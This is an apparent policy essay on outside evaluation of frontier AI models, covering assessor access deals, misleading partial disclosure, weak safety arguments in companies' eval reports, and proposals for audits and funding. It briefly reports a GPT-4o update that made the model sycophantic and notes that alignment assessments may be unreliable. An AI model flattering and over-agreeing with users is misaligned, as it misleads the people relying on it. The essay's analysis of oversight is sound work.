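The three dismissed researchers thought OpenAI was retreating. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, since Altman had already publicly promised the access.

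OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking key safety claims. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request formal statements about things they learn informally. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

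The agreements may well satisfy the Accord, which asks for much less, but they don't provide "employee-like access" in any ordinary sense, because most employees can message a colleague without asking the company first. Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier, so a lack of standards doesn't explain the difference.

The assessments can still be useful, because a narrow question can get a clear answer. The Hugging Face investigators learned a lot in six days with a list of seven. Calvin and thezvi both said the work would be valuable as a first step, and OpenAI calls it a first phase.

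These critics could be specific because OpenAI and the assessors had published the terms. Von Arx's point about approved interviewees came from Apollo's announcement, and METR's published proposal showed what OpenAI had left out. If OpenAI had said only that four independent organisations had "deep access", outsiders would have had little to compare with Altman's promise. Apollo drew more detailed criticism than Goodfire partly because it had disclosed more. The volume of complaints is therefore not good evidence that Apollo had the worse deal.

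The published terms also include a plan by OpenAI and Transluce for a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, so readers can check whether it takes place. Transluce would see more models and learn how evaluation results influence OpenAI's decisions to release them. This would bring at least one assessor closer to checking how the company itself behaves.

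## When does partial disclosure mislead?

A company has some reason to disclose less if disclosing more draws more criticism, as it did for Apollo Research. It can leave information out without writing anything false.

A true statement can mislead readers because they fill in what it omits. Someone who learns that a respected laboratory tested a model will probably assume the laboratory thoroughly tested the version on sale, when it may have had only two days with an earlier version.

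An omission is poor evidence that anyone meant to deceive. A writer may have cut a paragraph for length, or a tester may have asked to stay anonymous. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes tricks that skew companies' model reports, but notes that exaggeration needn't be deliberate, because it's hard to know how well a model performs. Whether a disclosure misleads depends on what readers come to believe, not on anyone's motives.

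### Scope, head counts and versions

When a company names a tester without giving the scope of the test, readers tend to guess the scope from the tester's reputation, so a famous name is probably the most misleading. Suppose a government institute spends two days checking whether a model will help hackers. "The institute tested our model before release" would be true, but it might reassure a parent worried about advice on self-harm, which the institute never tested. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of existing evaluation reports, found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had.

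Readers easily mistake the number of experts a company consulted for a measure of how much those experts changed the product. OpenAI's figure of more than 170 mental health experts would be the same if the company had followed all their advice or none of it. A head count can also hide opposition. OpenAI's well-being council unanimously objected to adult mode, yet the company could truthfully have said that it had discussed the plan with its expert council.

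Tests also go out of date when a company changes the model. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI's own testing failed to catch this, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. The model was still called GPT-4o, so a reader could easily have applied earlier test results to a version that behaved differently. A company may also add safeguards after testing, in which case the results can make the released model look less safe than it is. Readers need to know what changed between the test and the release, and whether the changes made the model more or less safe.

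### Five testers and one clean result

Reporting only the favourable tests can do more damage than any of these omissions. An invented example shows how much.

Suppose a company hires five outside testers to look for one dangerous fault. If the model has the fault, each tester has a 40% chance of missing it, independently of the others. A model without the fault always passes. Before hearing any results, a reader thinks the model is equally likely to have the fault or not.

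The company then announces that all five testers found nothing. A sound model would produce this result every time. A faulty model would produce it only if all five testers missed the fault:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.01024

Because the prior odds are equal, the chance that the model is sound is the probability of the result under "sound" divided by the sum of its probabilities under "sound" and "faulty":

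1 / (1 + 0.01024) ≈ 0.99

The announcement has raised the reader's confidence from 50% to about 99%.

Now suppose the company would mention only testers who found nothing, and the reader hears that at least one did so. A sound model always yields such a tester. A faulty model fails to yield one only if all five testers catch the fault, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or 0.07776. It therefore yields at least one clean result with this probability:

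1 − 0.07776 = 0.92224

The chance that the model is sound is now:

1 / (1 + 0.92224) ≈ 0.52

The reader has learned almost nothing, because the company could have made the same announcement about a faulty model 92% of the time. The probability that the model is sound is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.92), or about 52%. A reader who assumed that the company had hired only one tester would calculate 1 / (1 + 0.4), or about 71%. The whole difference comes from not knowing how many testers there were and how the company chose which to mention.

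The 99% figure is too high unless the testers make independent mistakes. If all five used the same method and had the same blind spot, they would all miss the fault. Five clean results would then be no stronger evidence than one, and the reader should be 71% confident. Real testers probably fall somewhere in between, which is a good reason for companies to disclose the testers' methods as well as their number.

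A company can also choose which prompts or scoring rule to report within a single test. PaLM, an older Google language model, often did worse when testers asked it to reason in steps, although this usually helps language models. Asterisk says that PaLM is now generally considered worse than the earlier GPT-3.5 for most uses, and that readers who trusted the press release would have reached the wrong conclusion. Scoring rules can matter even more. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on the scoring rule.

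### What "independent" leaves out

A company may call a tester independent because the tester chose its own methods, while keeping the right to review the tester's report. Whether this misleads readers depends on what the company can do with that right.

The example of the invented fault also works with one tester. If the company can only block a report, a published clean report still makes the reader 71% confident that the model doesn't have the fault, since the company would have had no reason to block it. But if no report appears, readers can't tell whether the tester found the fault or never wrote a report. If the company can also cut findings from the text, and always would, even a faulty model gets a clean-looking report, so the report is no evidence either way and the reader's confidence stays at 50%.

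That is the worst case, and there's no evidence that any company named here has done it. But the calculation shows why METR's assurance that OpenAI's review left its conclusions unchanged is useful. Readers who trust METR can set aside the worst case, which would make its report meaningless. An evaluator can't give such an assurance if its contract forbids it to mention the company's role, as Epoch AI's contract for FrontierMath did.

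### From a test score to "safe"

A company can disclose the testers, the model version and every score, and still not explain why those scores mean the model is safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who runs the website AI Lab Watch, criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 9, 2025). He argued that the companies often reported that their models did well on tests of dangerous abilities, then concluded that the danger was acceptable without explaining why.

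Stein-Perlman's clearest example is OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It said one was "reaching saturation", which means models were scoring too high for the test to distinguish between them. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it didn't say what result would have led it to conclude that o3 could already do so. Stein-Perlman thought the scores seemed to suggest dangerous abilities, and certainly didn't rule them out.

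OpenAI's reasoning about hacking had a similar gap. It said its models didn't do well enough on professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. But its Deep Research tool solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been high enough to worry about.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need the company's stronger safeguards against biological weapons, and repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so a weaker model could still be dangerous too. For one set of three hacking exercises on simulated networks, Anthropic said only that Opus 4 achieved "generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them.

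Stein-Perlman was less critical of Google DeepMind's hacking results, which he considered low enough to suggest that the company's conclusion was right. He still objected that the company hadn't stated its thresholds or what would change that conclusion.

He also argued that weak elicitation made models look less capable than they were. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored 0.21 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR scored 0.51 with the same model. Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Both figures could be correct, but a reader who saw only 0.15 would think the model much less useful to a researcher than a reader who saw 0.72 would.

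Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked these elicitation examples because there wasn't enough public information for a systematic analysis. They show that large underestimates happen, but not how often. His main complaint has better support, because Reed and colleagues noticed the same gap when they graded the three companies' reports.

The companies have some answers. Anthropic noted in its own report that its scores weren't directly comparable to METR's, though Stein-Perlman wanted it to explain why. He also accepts that some of the companies' choices might look better to someone with more information than the published summaries contain. A company could add that it bases these decisions on many results together, not on any single score. That's a fair reason not to have one fixed threshold, but the company could still explain how it weighed the results, which wouldn't normally help anyone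 build a weapon.

None of this shows that o3 or Sonnet 4 was unsafe to release, since a conclusion can be correct even if the published argument for it is bad. The analysis is more than a year old, and OpenAI's reasoning on GPT-6 Astra was easier to follow because it compared the model's attacks on hardened targets with the definition of Critical in the company's framework. But the criticism has since spread to other kinds of test. In a later article published by Redwood Research, the writer argues that assessments of models' alignment are less reliable than companies' system cards and risk reports suggest.

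### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that selective disclosure shouldn't work. They reasoned that buyers will treat a seller's silence as bad news, which forces nearly every seller to disclose.

Suppose five companies have models with safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can prove its score at no cost. If all five stay silent, readers assume an average score of 3. The companies with 4 and 5 disclose because their scores are above that average. Readers now assume that the silent companies average 2, which gives the company with 3 a reason to disclose. The average for the remaining two falls to 1.5, so the company with 2 discloses as well. Only the company with 1 is left, and readers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

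In real markets, many sellers stay silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats this failure of unravelling as one of the main puzzles in the field. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) draws on that review to list possible reasons. Disclosure may be costly or hard for buyers to understand. Sellers may avoid collecting information so that nobody can demand it. They may also fear lawsuits, or worry that disclosing good news today will make it harder to explain their silence when the news is bad.

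Several of these reasons apply to AI companies. OpenAI faces lawsuits over ChatGPT, so its lawyers may reasonably be cautious about any document that describes a model's failures. Readers can notice CAISI's absence from the Astra card only because OpenAI credited it in an earlier card. And outsiders often can't verify a result from an unreleased version of a model, though the theory requires that disclosures be verifiable.

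The argument also assumes that every seller knows the quality of its own product. As *Certification Design with Common Values* explains, the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers don't know, those with poor products can stay silent and pass for uninformed. The five-tester example shows how well this can work. If every company hired five testers and mentioned any who found nothing, silence would prove that a model was faulty, because a sound model always passes. But suppose that half of all companies hire no outside testers, whether their models are sound or not. A sound model then leads to silence with probability 0.5, and a faulty one with probability:

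0.5 + (0.5 × 0.07776) ≈ 0.539

A reader who hears nothing should still put the chance that the model is sound at 48%, barely below the original 50%. The Seoul signatories' promise to say whether outsiders took part matters because, if companies that used no testers have to say so, other companies will find it harder to hide bad results by staying silent.

Jin, Luca and Martin also tested the theory in a laboratory, under conditions that should have favoured it. One player, the sender, saw a number and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. Participants played 45 rounds, switching randomly between roles so they could learn how both sides thought.

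Unravelling still failed. Many receivers guessed far higher than the average withheld number, so senders with fairly low numbers did better by staying silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), the published version of the paper, reports that senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average. The senders who withheld bad news generally understood that receivers wouldn't be suspicious enough.

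Receivers improved when they learned the true number after every round, but AI users rarely get such feedback. Telling receivers what share of senders had disclosed at each level of quality also helped. That would be hard to do for AI because nobody has a reliable list of how safe each model is. Comparisons such as the Future of Life Institute's index can show who disclosed what, but they can't show what the silent companies knew.

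### When disclosing a conflict backfires

An experiment with jars of coins suggests that disclosing conflicts of interest doesn't always help. If silence is a problem, then, requiring testers and advisers to disclose their conflicts may not solve it. Yet virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, recruited students at Carnegie Mellon University to guess how much money was in six jars, which held between $10 and $30 each. Some students, the advisers, could examine each jar closely and suggest a value. The others, the estimators, read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Depending on the group, advisers earned more when the estimator's guess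 was accurate or when it was too high. In one of the groups where advisers earned more for high guesses, estimators saw a note in large type under the advice disclosing this conflict of interest.

Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives results for the 147 participants. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Adviser's bonus | Average advice | Average guess | Average error | Estimator's pay per round | Adviser's pay per round |
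|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 | $1.69 |
| For high guesses, hidden | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 | $1.50 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested higher values when the note disclosed the conflict. The researchers suggest that advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected estimators to apply, or may have felt less guilty because the estimators had fair warning. With disclosure, estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more on average, but the advice had risen by $4. Their errors were therefore larger, and they seem to have earned less, though the difference in pay just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

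Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin-jar experiment. Students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes happened to be closer to the truth, and ignoring it could make a guess worse. In a second experiment, 261 people estimated the prices of four local houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers kept the same partner throughout and wrote the disclosures by hand. Those who gained from high guesses suggested an average of $236,137 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings in much the same way as in the coin-jar experiment.

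Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments have produced mixed results on whether disclosure works, but they think the experiments in which it worked made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. The original researchers also cautioned, in a passage quoted in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*, "We do not believe that this is a general result".

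Unlike the students, who were anonymous, AI evaluators have reputations to protect, and other experts can retest a released model. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had to worry about their reputations, and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This is less reassuring for AI testing, where an evaluator's clients are often the AI companies themselves, so competition could reward leniency.

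The experiments are stronger evidence about readers than about evaluators. Estimators knew that their advisers gained from high guesses and still couldn't correct for it. A reader who learns that OpenAI pays a tester has much the same problem, because nobody can say how many percentage points to subtract from the tester's result. The reader would benefit more from knowing what the company cut from a report, or whether an unpaid tester reached the same result.

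### Can more disclosure leave readers worse informed?

In *Seeing without knowing*, an article about holding algorithms accountable, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue more broadly against relying on openness. They say people often assume that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it, and they describe ten ways this assumption fails.

A company can publish so much in a system card that readers miss the important part, whether by accident or on purpose. The Astra card is a mild example, since Apollo's caveats appear far below OpenAI's confident summary. Transparency also relies on individuals to interpret what is disclosed, which takes time and expertise. And exposing an organisation's faults may change nothing if it doesn't mind public criticism.

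Ananny and Crawford draw more on history and philosophy than on experiments, so their article doesn't show how often these failures happen. They call for people to examine how the whole system works, including the staff, rules and institutions around the software, not for secrecy. Embedded assessors can do some of this examination.

### When a partial statement still helps

The best defence of partial disclosure is that it gives outsiders something to check. Meta once reported that a model scored poorly on some hacking tests. According to Stein-Perlman, other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. The model still didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's reason for thinking so was wrong. If Meta had said only that it had tested the model and found no danger, outsiders would have had much more trouble finding the mistake.

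Stein-Perlman's analysis depended on the reports he criticised. Transformer similarly quotes an analyst who praised OpenAI for sharing its biology tests of o1-preview and then wrote, "I can't tell if o1-preview meets OpenAI's definition of 'high risk.'" This was unflattering for OpenAI, but the public was better off knowing that the evidence was inconclusive.

This defence works only if the claim is specific enough for someone to show that it is wrong. OpenAI published Irregular's exact score for Astra, which Irregular could contradict if it were inaccurate. A claim like "Outside experts found our safeguards robust" is much harder to dispute, because readers can't tell who the experts were or what they counted as robust.

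Someone outside the company also needs to be able to check its summary of a test. Anyone can test a released model, but outsiders can't rerun a test on a checkpoint that the company has deleted or never released. In that case, the original tester may be the only one who can correct a misleading summary, so a contract that stops the tester from speaking removes the main benefit of naming the tester. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may also help prevent misleading summaries.

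The timing of a correction also matters. One that arrives two months after release can improve the next model's tests, but it comes too late for people who have already relied on the first claim. It may not even change their minds. Cain's dissertation describes research in which people still partly held a belief after learning that the evidence for it was completely discredited.

Critics should therefore be careful not to treat an incomplete statement as worse than none, since companies could respond by publishing less. A reader who knows how a company chooses what to publish can only gain from a true statement, even if the gain is as small as the step from 50% to 52%. The harm comes when readers don't know how the company chooses. In the invented example, the company could prevent it by saying that it had hired five testers and how many of them found nothing.

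## What do critics ask for, and what speaks against it?

A company can disclose in one sentence how many outside testers it hired and how many found nothing. Critics want much more, and some of their demands would require new laws or new institutions.

The most detailed proposals date from 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check the confidential evidence behind companies' safety claims. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out who should license, assign and pay the organisations that verify AI systems. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and Kalkar and Chowdhury work at Humane Intelligence. Some of the people asking for more outside evaluation therefore work at organisations that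 would probably be hired to do it, though they also know from experience what goes wrong.

### Names and conflicts of interest

Naming evaluators is the easiest demand to meet. Brundage and colleagues point out that if a good evaluator stays anonymous, other companies can't hire them because they have never heard of them.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard for independent evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Their pay can't depend on the results, and anyone who holds shares in the company, or whose immediate family does, should stay out of the evaluation.

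Many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. Many of these companies are private, so former employees can't easily sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders from leading an audit but let them join the team if they disclosed their holdings. A recent employee could do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor.

This seems workable, but the researchers acknowledge that a lead auditor with no conflicts of interest could be a "front" for a subcontractor who does the real work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

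Some ties are too vague to list on a disclosure form. Kalkar and colleagues quote researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff. Those researchers fear a "monoculture" in which both groups think about AI risk in the same way. Nobody has a good test for this yet. But the difficulty of disclosing someone's outlook is no reason to leave out shareholdings, fees and past jobs, which are easy to list.

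### Access, time and scope

Canada's industry ministry, ISED, wants evaluators to explain why they developed a test, which risks it covers and in which contexts its results apply. *Audit Cards* proposes a checklist to fill the gaps it identifies in evaluation reports. The checklist would apply to every type of assessment and supplement system cards.

AEF-1 also covers the conditions evaluators work under, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises. An evaluator must at least be able to put its own questions to the model, and ideally can also study the model's internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

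A checklist works only if people mean the same thing by "access". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with a model, what the company tells them about it and how much time they have, and proposes three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | When it might be enough |
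|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send queries and read the outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 (grey-box) | See some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 (white-box) | See all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

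The levels are meant to clarify the EU Code of Practice, which requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word precisely. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. More time and information can also stop them from overstating a danger, which should appeal to companies. Evaluators have had short deadlines at Anthropic as well as OpenAI; Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

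Companies worry about security, and with some reason. An evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities may work out details of its architecture. Someone with a helpful-only version could use it to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and reading rooms on company premises. They also suggest tools that let evaluators run deeper tests without handling the model itself, but admit that some are too slow or cumbersome for large models.

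Most of these objections to giving evaluators deep access don't apply to publishing how much access they had. A competitor would learn nothing useful from "black-box access for four business days". Brundage and colleagues do concede that companies often shouldn't publish the details of an audit's scope, perhaps because the details could point attackers to a suspected weakness. But they insist that readers need to know who did an assessment, and when, why and how.

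The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants regulators to have deep access as well. It welcomes draft EU rules that would let the European Commission's evaluations draw on model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access a company gives its own employees. The institute argues that some systemic risks don't show up when evaluators can only query the model.

### Publishing without the company's approval

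In October 2026, Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's reports, so a frontier company can evidently operate without such a right. Anthropic still reviews the reports for secrets, which is reasonable. Companies also need a chance to correct mistakes, because a false claim that a model can help build a weapon could do serious damage before anyone retracted it.

Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct facts and add evidence at set points in an audit. The auditor would keep a record of the company's objections, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. But they are cautious about what the public should get. Under one of their options, the company itself would publish a summary and the auditor would attest that it was fair. That would give the auditor less freedom than METR has at Anthropic.

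Kalkar and colleagues divide the findings by audience:

- The company and the body that licenses verifiers get the full report, as does a regulator or court if the company needs to fix something.
- A business that uses the model gets the findings relevant to its own use.
- Standards bodies and policymakers get anonymous findings pooled from many evaluations.
- The public gets a statement of what the verifier examined, the overall result and its limitations.

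A public statement like this could be rather short on detail. It would still be better than a mention of an unnamed "external" tester, because the verifier would have to state which version and use of the model the result covered.

A right to publish is less useful if the company can withhold the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let verifiers report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, so that a company couldn't pass by refusing to answer. Brundage and colleagues go further and would have auditors count it against a company if it refused access without a good reason, as financial auditors can under existing standards. This seems fair as long as somebody neutral decides what counts as a good reason.

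Adan and colleagues argue that even a full right to publish doesn't make an evaluator independent. They say evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep testing over time. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute created tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Its staff were credited as co-authors of the report. But Singapore and the UK led the testing, and no public document shows that Kenya ran a model itself.

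In these cases, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing power, data, funding or model access it required were partly independent at best. The sample is small, drawn from public documents, and includes no contracts between AI companies and evaluators such as METR. The finding still applies to these evaluators, since METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to learn enough to form a view.

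### Researchers without an invitation

Companies' terms of service may forbid the sort of probing that finds dangerous faults, even though anyone with an account can in principle test a released model. Brundage and colleagues say that rules written to deter misuse can leave honest researchers afraid of losing their accounts or facing legal action. Experts at the 2024 university workshop where Chowdhury spoke called for legal protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

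Critics usually propose a safe harbour, a promise that researchers who follow certain rules won't face a ban or a lawsuit for their work. The obvious worry is that a criminal caught extracting bomb-making instructions would claim to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only people who responsibly report what they find, don't steal or misuse sensitive data and don't break other laws. In a dispute, the researcher would have to show that they had met these conditions.

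This is a good answer, and companies don't need to wait for legislation. They could publish permission to test, open a channel for reports and promise not to retaliate, as many already do for ordinary software flaws. But a company can't make promises for others, so if a researcher's experiment broke into a third party's computers, as the companies' own tests did in 2026, that party could still sue.

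Invited auditors face a different legal risk. A developer, which has far more money than they do, might sue them over an honest report that hurt its share price. Some auditors could reasonably refuse to examine the most dangerous models, which most need checking. But if the law protected auditors too generously, it might leave neither them nor the developer liable when something went wrong. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have given licensed verifiers immunity except for "willful misconduct", which would seem to protect careless ones too.

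### Who should pay

Kalkar and colleagues base their case for separating payment from evaluation on the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Agencies that wanted the business had a reason to be lenient. Investors trusted the ratings and lost money when the housing market collapsed.

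Finance also has a rule of thumb that a client providing more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees may threaten the auditor's independence. Frontier AI evaluators would struggle to stay under that limit, since even an evaluator with four equally large clients would get 25% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, but they cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings against auditors depending on a few large clients.

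Kalkar and colleagues propose a legal requirement for AI companies to pay fees into a common fund in advance, with larger fees for larger jobs. Verifiers would bid for each job with a plan that set out the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee independent of the companies would choose between them, and the fund would pay for each completed stage whatever the result. A company could object to the chosen verifier only if it documented a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto.

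Some industries already have to fund oversight without choosing who carries it out. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Public companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a voluntary version, in which the Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members to provide the initial funding. Companies could set this up much faster, but the Forum is their own industry body, and they could stop paying. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post, but the board still depends on Meta for further funding.

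A compulsory fund would avoid that problem but create others. It would require a new law, a new licensing body and a new fund administrator. A slow administrator could delay releases, and a badly chosen verifier could miss problems that the company's preferred one would have found. The fund also would not give evaluators access to models, which can matter more to them than fees.

Brundage and colleagues did not settle on a payment model, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. One possible compromise is the arrangement used by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order an expert review of a financial firm and choose the reviewer, while the firm pays. An AI regulator could do the same without needing a large fund to pay reviewers.

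### Auditors and the four assurance levels

Some safety evidence should never become public, so readers cannot check it themselves. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine this evidence and publish a conclusion. They want the audits to cover the whole company, because an accurate report on one model can give a false picture of the rest of the company. For example, an auditor might approve a public model while staff use a riskier one internally, or the company might loosen a filter a week after the audit.

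The researchers propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are separate from Charnock's access levels. An AAL indicates how confident the auditor is in its conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an audit could reach a high AAL and still conclude that the company's safeguards are very poor.

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They can query several versions, read the chain of thought, switch safety filters on and off and see some internal documents. They should notice dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. But they take most of the company's statements on trust and wouldn't discover a model the company hadn't mentioned. The researchers count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

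An audit at AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months. Auditors see some of the models' internals, samples of training logs and records of how the company uses its computing power. They interview staff from several departments, repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. These checks can expose sloppy work, cherry-picked results and policies that nobody follows. But the auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. METR's team at Anthropic seems to have much of this access.

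At AAL-3, or high assurance, auditors stay for years and can examine any model, process or decision. They track computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run, and someone other than the company pays them. They would catch most attempts at concealment, but could still miss a sophisticated deception that corrupted their monitoring tools.

AAL-4, or very high assurance, is for cases where the company may be trying hard to cheat. Several independent teams make surprise inspections, check hardware for tampering and use records that nobody can secretly alter. The researchers intend it for purposes such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. They consider AAL-4 infeasible today and AAL-3 very difficult at best.

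They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Cost is therefore a weak objection to AAL-2 for companies with revenues in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

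A better objection is that auditors have few specific requirements to check companies against. Laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy but let them decide much of what it says. OpenAI's promise that it "may solicit" outside advice, for example, is so loose that an auditor would find little to check.

Legislators have acted before standards were agreed. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California's SB 813 became law in September 2026 and lets the state designate verifiers, but doesn't require any developer to use one.

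An audit can also reassure people too much. In finance, the public often believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on letting the manufacturer certify too much of its own work. They want a body like the PCAOB to inspect AI auditors and remove bad ones, and they want certificates to lapse when a model changes significantly. These are sensible safeguards, but they admit that financial auditors still struggle with conflicts of interest despite similar reforms. Printing the assurance level on every report would help, because readers could at least see what the auditor hadn't tried to rule out.

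### What the companies' reasons justify hiding

Companies have the strongest case for secrecy when details could help someone cause harm. A working protocol for growing a pathogen or a reliable way past a model's safeguards should stay secret. In biology, even test questions and their answers can contain dangerous information. Government institutes haven't agreed on what evaluators should share, which UK AISI calls "an open question" in its account of their discussions. But disclosing who the evaluators were, how many days they had or that the company could edit their report wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. For the dangerous details, a company can use the attestations that STREAM allows.

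Trade secrecy can justify withholding a model's architecture, training data and internal tools. It might also justify withholding an evaluator's exact fee, since the evaluator has to negotiate with other clients. The company could still disclose that it paid the evaluator and roughly what share of the evaluator's income came from the contract. A review right is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret, particularly now that OpenAI has published its own review clause.

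The security of unreleased models is a serious concern. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. A small evaluator with access to an unreleased model could be an easier target than the model's developer. A company may therefore have good reason not to name an evaluator during testing, but that reason no longer applies once the evaluator's access ends.

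Test questions are a slightly different case, because evaluators often need to hide them from the company. If a model has seen the questions in training, a high score may show only that it remembers the answers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on an evaluator's questions without the evaluator's consent. Evaluators could also add distinctive text to their tests to help detect later whether a company had trained a model on those tests. The risk that a model will be trained on the questions justifies keeping most of them private, but a company can still say how many there were and publish an example.

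Cost and delay are also problems. Leading companies release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The 20 business days that an independent evaluation often needs under AEF-1 would take up nearly half the time between releases. Staff also have to set up accounts, answer questions and protect confidential material. Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate", and a short test may well be appropriate for a minor update. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would save some time. Even a company that allowed only four days for testing can report that in a few words.

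### Too few evaluators

All these demands depend on a small pool of people. If governments required deep audits of every frontier developer now, the same few organisations would have to do most of them, probably in a hurry. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills, and accrediting auditors at several levels.

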